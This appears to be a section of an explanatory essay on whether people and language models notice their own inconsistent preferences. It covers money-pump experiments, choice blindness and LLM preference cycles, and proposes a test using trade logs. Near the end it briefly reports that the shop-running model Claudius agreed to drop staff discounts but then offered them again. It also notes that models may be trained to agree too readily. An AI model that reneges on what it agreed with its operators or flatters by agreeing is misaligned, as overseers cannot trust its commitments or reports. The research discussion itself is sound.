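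Andon Labs is more positive about its vending agent. In June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the agent was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted people could do much better now. This is the company's own assessment, and it concerns the business as a whole. A profitable shop could still lose $60 going round a loop without anyone noticing.

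None of these trials offered an agent a loop of swaps, so they can't show whether it would have noticed one. A more direct test would offer an agent the dean's three trades in separate episodes, with a shared ledger in half of the runs. If the agent completes the loop just as often with the ledger, the researchers could check whether it read the relevant entry. If it read the entry and still completed the loop, a better memory would not have prevented the loss.

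## Whether people and language models notice their own inconsistency

A log that contains a loop helps an agent only if the agent recognises that the loop shows its preferences are inconsistent. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people recognise their own inconsistency, mostly using preference reversal, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe the classic experiment. One bet offers a large chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the first bet but price the second higher, while few do the opposite.

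### A student who saw the loss

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of an interview with a college student whose answers followed this pattern. He had compared and priced two bets three times each. The last column gives the average result of each bet if someone played it many times:

| | Win | Lose | His prices | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1,600 points (11 in 36) | 150 points (25 in 36) | 500, 650, 550 | 385 |
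| Bet B | 400 points (35 in 36) | 100 points (1 in 36) | 400, 400, 400 | 386 |

He chose B over A every time, but the prices he gave imply that he would take A over 450 points and 450 points over B. These preferences form a loop, and a single mistaken answer can't explain it because he repeated his answers.

Lichtenstein first pointed out the conflict in words. The student agreed that it was "kind of strange" and said it showed that his reasoning wasn't so good, but he saw no need to change anything. He suggested that perhaps he just liked a sure thing.

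She then took him through the trades, and he agreed to pay 550 points for bet A and then to swap it for bet B. After the swap, before she had made the last offer, he said "I'm losing money". She bought B back for 401 points, one more than his price, which left him with no bet and 149 fewer points. He then accepted that his answers were inconsistent.

He still couldn't say which answer was wrong. He thought he would look at the 550 first, but he would have to cut it to 399 or less to remove the conflict. He said he would do that "just to make myself look rational", because A was worth more than that to him. He also didn't think he would be happier playing A than B.

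The two bets have almost the same average result, so there is little wrong with choosing B, but his price for A was 165 points above its average. This suggests that the price was the mistake but doesn't prove it, since someone might enjoy a long shot enough to pay extra for it.

The student noticed the loss quickly, but Lichtenstein had already found the inconsistency, explained it and designed the trades. Other people may be harder to persuade. *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run* (Wedell and Bockenholt, 1990) cites a 1986 report by Slovic that most people stood by their answers when confronted with this kind of inconsistency.

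### Learning from losses

Economists turned the interviewer's trades into experiments on arbitrage, which means profiting from inconsistent prices. An early study was *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985). In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put people whose choices and prices conflicted through a cycle of losing trades. According to Loomes and colleagues, these people quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they did the same with new pairs of bets.

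Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether the lesson would carry over to decisions where nobody was exploiting people's inconsistency. It did, even when the choices were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering the price they put on the long shot, which is the answer the student first thought of changing.

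In 2007, Cherry and Shogren got similar results by teaching people about money pumps with made-up examples, so a real loss wasn't necessary. They also found that people who had been through real or hypothetical pumps later put lower values on unlikely prizes outside the pairs of bets.

These results could mean that people realised they had been overpricing long shots, and so had found a cause of their losses. They could also mean that people learned only that low prices stopped the losses. Either lesson would carry over to new bets.

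One could separate them by testing the opposite reversal, in which someone chooses the long shot but prices the safer bet higher. Lowering the long shot's price would make this conflict worse, so someone who understood the problem would raise that price or lower the safer bet's.

An agent that responds only to the size of its losses may also stop too early. If the student had cut his price for A from 550 to 450, he would have lost 49 points per lap instead of 149, but his preferences would still have formed a loop.

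### What markets teach

Loomes and colleagues doubt that these experiments resemble ordinary life, where a clear loss rarely follows within minutes of the decision that caused it, except in confidence tricks. They think people avoid such tricks mostly by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by having consistent preferences. The job candidate could escape the dean in the same way without learning about the cycle.

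Ordinary markets give patchier feedback. Suppose someone values a mug at $5 but bids $8 for it by mistake, in an auction where the winners all pay the highest losing bid:

| Price | Result | Does the bidder pay for the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | Buys the mug and gains $1 | No |
| $6 | Buys the mug and loses $1 | Yes |
| $9 | Doesn't buy the mug | No |

The bidder has reason to reconsider only if the price falls between the mug's value and the bid. An agent could therefore repeat the mistake for years without a loss that draws attention to it.

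People can also become more consistent without noticing their inconsistency. In repeated auctions, bids tend to drift towards the prices people have already seen, which economists call a shaping effect. When sellers compete and the second-lowest asking price sets the market price, the market price is usually below what a typical seller asked, so sellers who follow it lower their own asking prices. The price of a long shot has further to fall than the price of a safer bet, so the gap between them shrinks and preference reversals become less frequent.

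Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, found that after five rounds of an auction, people's prices generally agreed with their choices. But sellers had also moved their prices towards earlier market prices. In an experiment designed to control for this effect, Loomes and colleagues found that market experience did not reduce preference reversals. It did reduce another anomaly, the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. An agent whose recent prices are consistent should therefore check whether it copied them from the market.

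Keeping score of outcomes may help people notice their inconsistency more than trading does. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that when bets were purely hypothetical, stable preferences with random errors could not explain the difference between people's choices and the prices they gave. When people saw the bets played out, that explanation could not be ruled out, even if they won no money. The proposed reason is that people could "keep score" of the outcomes. A running score is a simple record, but the result concerns the overall pattern of answers and doesn't show that any particular person noticed a contradiction.

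### Showing people their own choices

In 1954, Leonard Savage wrote that in reversing one of his own preferences he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people see their inconsistencies the same way. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, for an experiment in three stages:

1. People decided which of several rules they would allow to choose for them. Under the transitivity rule, someone who took lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. To check that people weren't accepting every rule, the researchers also offered its opposite, which would give them C over A.
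2. People made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them taken from studies in which people had broken the rules.
3. The researchers showed each person every conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. The person could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

Any of these decisions could determine what people earned, so they had a reason to take each one seriously. In the first stage, 83% accepted the transitivity rule and 11% accepted its opposite. Yet 43% of those who accepted transitivity then broke it at least once. Across all six standard rules, people who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wanting to be consistent was evidently not enough to make people consistent, or to make them notice the conflict as they chose.

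Once they saw the conflict, most people who had broken transitivity changed their choices:

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |

The last column includes people who changed their choices but were still inconsistent, and people who changed both their choices and the rule. The first two rows suggest that people weren't just obeying whatever rule was on the screen, because they kept transitivity and revised their choices to fit it, but never did so for its opposite.

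People may have left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. They left 31% unresolved at their first chance to fix a violation of a given rule and 40% at their last, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. In a second version, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. People in this version also had more conflicts to review. Someone with a long record of choices might do better to check a little of it at a time.

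### How far the revisions can be trusted

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time to test whether people were more likely to change their choices to fit a standard rule than to fit its opposite. It found this for only two of the six rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires that someone who picks an option from a menu of three also picks it when one of the others is removed.

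Bayle and colleagues suggest that the other results depend partly on complexity. Three of the remaining rules involve combining lotteries, and people may not understand how they broke such a rule even after an explanation. People may also think about a rule and reject it. Humphrey and Kruse found in 2024 that people kept violating one of these three rules, the independence axiom, after reading Savage's argument for it.

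The transitivity result may also be partly due to easy questions. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three sets of lotteries used to test it, one option was probably clearly better than the others. Anyone whose choices formed a loop there had most likely not been paying attention, and could spot the mistake on a second look. The job candidate, by contrast, has a plausible reason for each of their three preferences, so they might not know which to change even after seeing them side by side.

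The researchers then ran an online experiment with 451 people, using only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had accepted and broken the rule revised 21% of their violations to fit it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The same figures in the original laboratory data were 71% and 17%. The effect was in the same direction online, but people left most violations uncorrected.

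In the first stage, 78% of the online participants accepted the standard rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. They may have read the rules carelessly, which would also help explain why they corrected so few of their choices.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* mostly measures what people do after someone else detects their inconsistency. The researchers used software to search the record, highlight the conflicting choices and explain which rule they broke. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both this approach and Humphrey and Kruse's alternative as involving some "education" or "preaching". To measure self-detection, researchers would have to give another group a list of their own choices, without the rules or highlighting, and count how many people found the inconsistency.

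### When the record is false

In all these experiments, people had an accurate record of their choices. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) studied what happens when the record is wrong. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

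People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Even with later reports of suspicion included, the figure was no more than about a quarter. Many people explained the choice they hadn't made as readily as their real ones, and some mentioned details that only the switched face had, such as earrings. The researchers named this effect "choice blindness".

One false entry in a log can create a cycle or hide one. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but its log wrongly records that it chose C over A. The log now contains a cycle that the agent's preferences don't. If the agent trusts the log, it might invent a reason for preferring C to A, then give up one of its other preferences to remove the conflict. Reversing one entry in the job candidate's record would turn a real cycle into an ordinary ranking.

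A reason the agent wrote down at the time can also expose a false entry. If the note reads "took A for the higher rank" but the log lists C, the agent can see that one of them is wrong.

In choice blindness, people missed a mismatch between a choice and its result, which is slightly different from missing a cycle, where their own choices conflict with each other. The stakes were also low, and the faces belonged to strangers. People would be more likely to notice a mismatch in something important to them, such as a job contract for a lower position than the one they asked for.

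### Language models

Researchers can easily measure a language model's inconsistency by asking it the same question many times without letting it see its earlier answers. But the order of the options can produce cycles that don't reflect the model's preferences. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If the questions are "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, and repeating the questions in the same order will make this cycle look more stable. Asking each question in both orders shows that the model has no preference between the options.

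In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models of various sizes to choose between pairs of described outcomes, showing each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Larger models' answers fitted better and contained fewer cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for someone who chooses at random.

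Combining the two orders makes sense for estimating what a model prefers, because an answer that depends only on position then counts as indifference. But a trader makes each offer in only one order. If a model tends to pick the first option, the trader could put whatever he wanted to sell at the top of the list. A model could therefore have very few cycles by this measure and still pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with.

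Cycles also appear when models judge which of two answers to the same request is better. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a judge could prefer one system's answer to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. The ranking of the systems then depended on which one the researchers used as the baseline. The order of the answers contributed to the problem. Comparing every pair of systems and fitting a score to all the results gave rankings closer to those based on human votes, but did not change the judge's preferences.

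*The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, divided budgets more consistently, as judged by GARP, than people did in a parallel experiment. But its consistency depended on the wording of the choices, much as irrelevant details affected the forecasts in Andrews and Sarkar's tests.

In these studies of choices, judgements and budgets, the researchers collected the answers, looked for cycles and calculated the scores. The models did not review their past answers for conflicts. A low rate of cycles therefore shows that a model's answers are consistent, but it doesn't show whether the model would notice if they weren't. A model with many cycles might find them easily if it could read its own log.

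The shopkeeping model Claudius agreed to drop its staff discounts but soon offered them again. This is only weak evidence that models notice their own inconsistency, because Claudius, like the student, accepted the problem after someone else had explained it. A model's agreement is even weaker evidence than a person's if its training has made it too ready to agree.

An experiment with the dean's three trades in separate episodes would need to allow for this, for example by giving the model its log without mentioning cycles. Some logs should contain no conflict, because a model that reports a problem in every log isn't distinguishing consistent choices from inconsistent ones. Others should contain one altered entry, to test whether the model justifies a choice it never made. The researchers could record separately whether the model mentions the loop, whether it identifies the cause, and whether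 it still accepts the same trades in a later episode.
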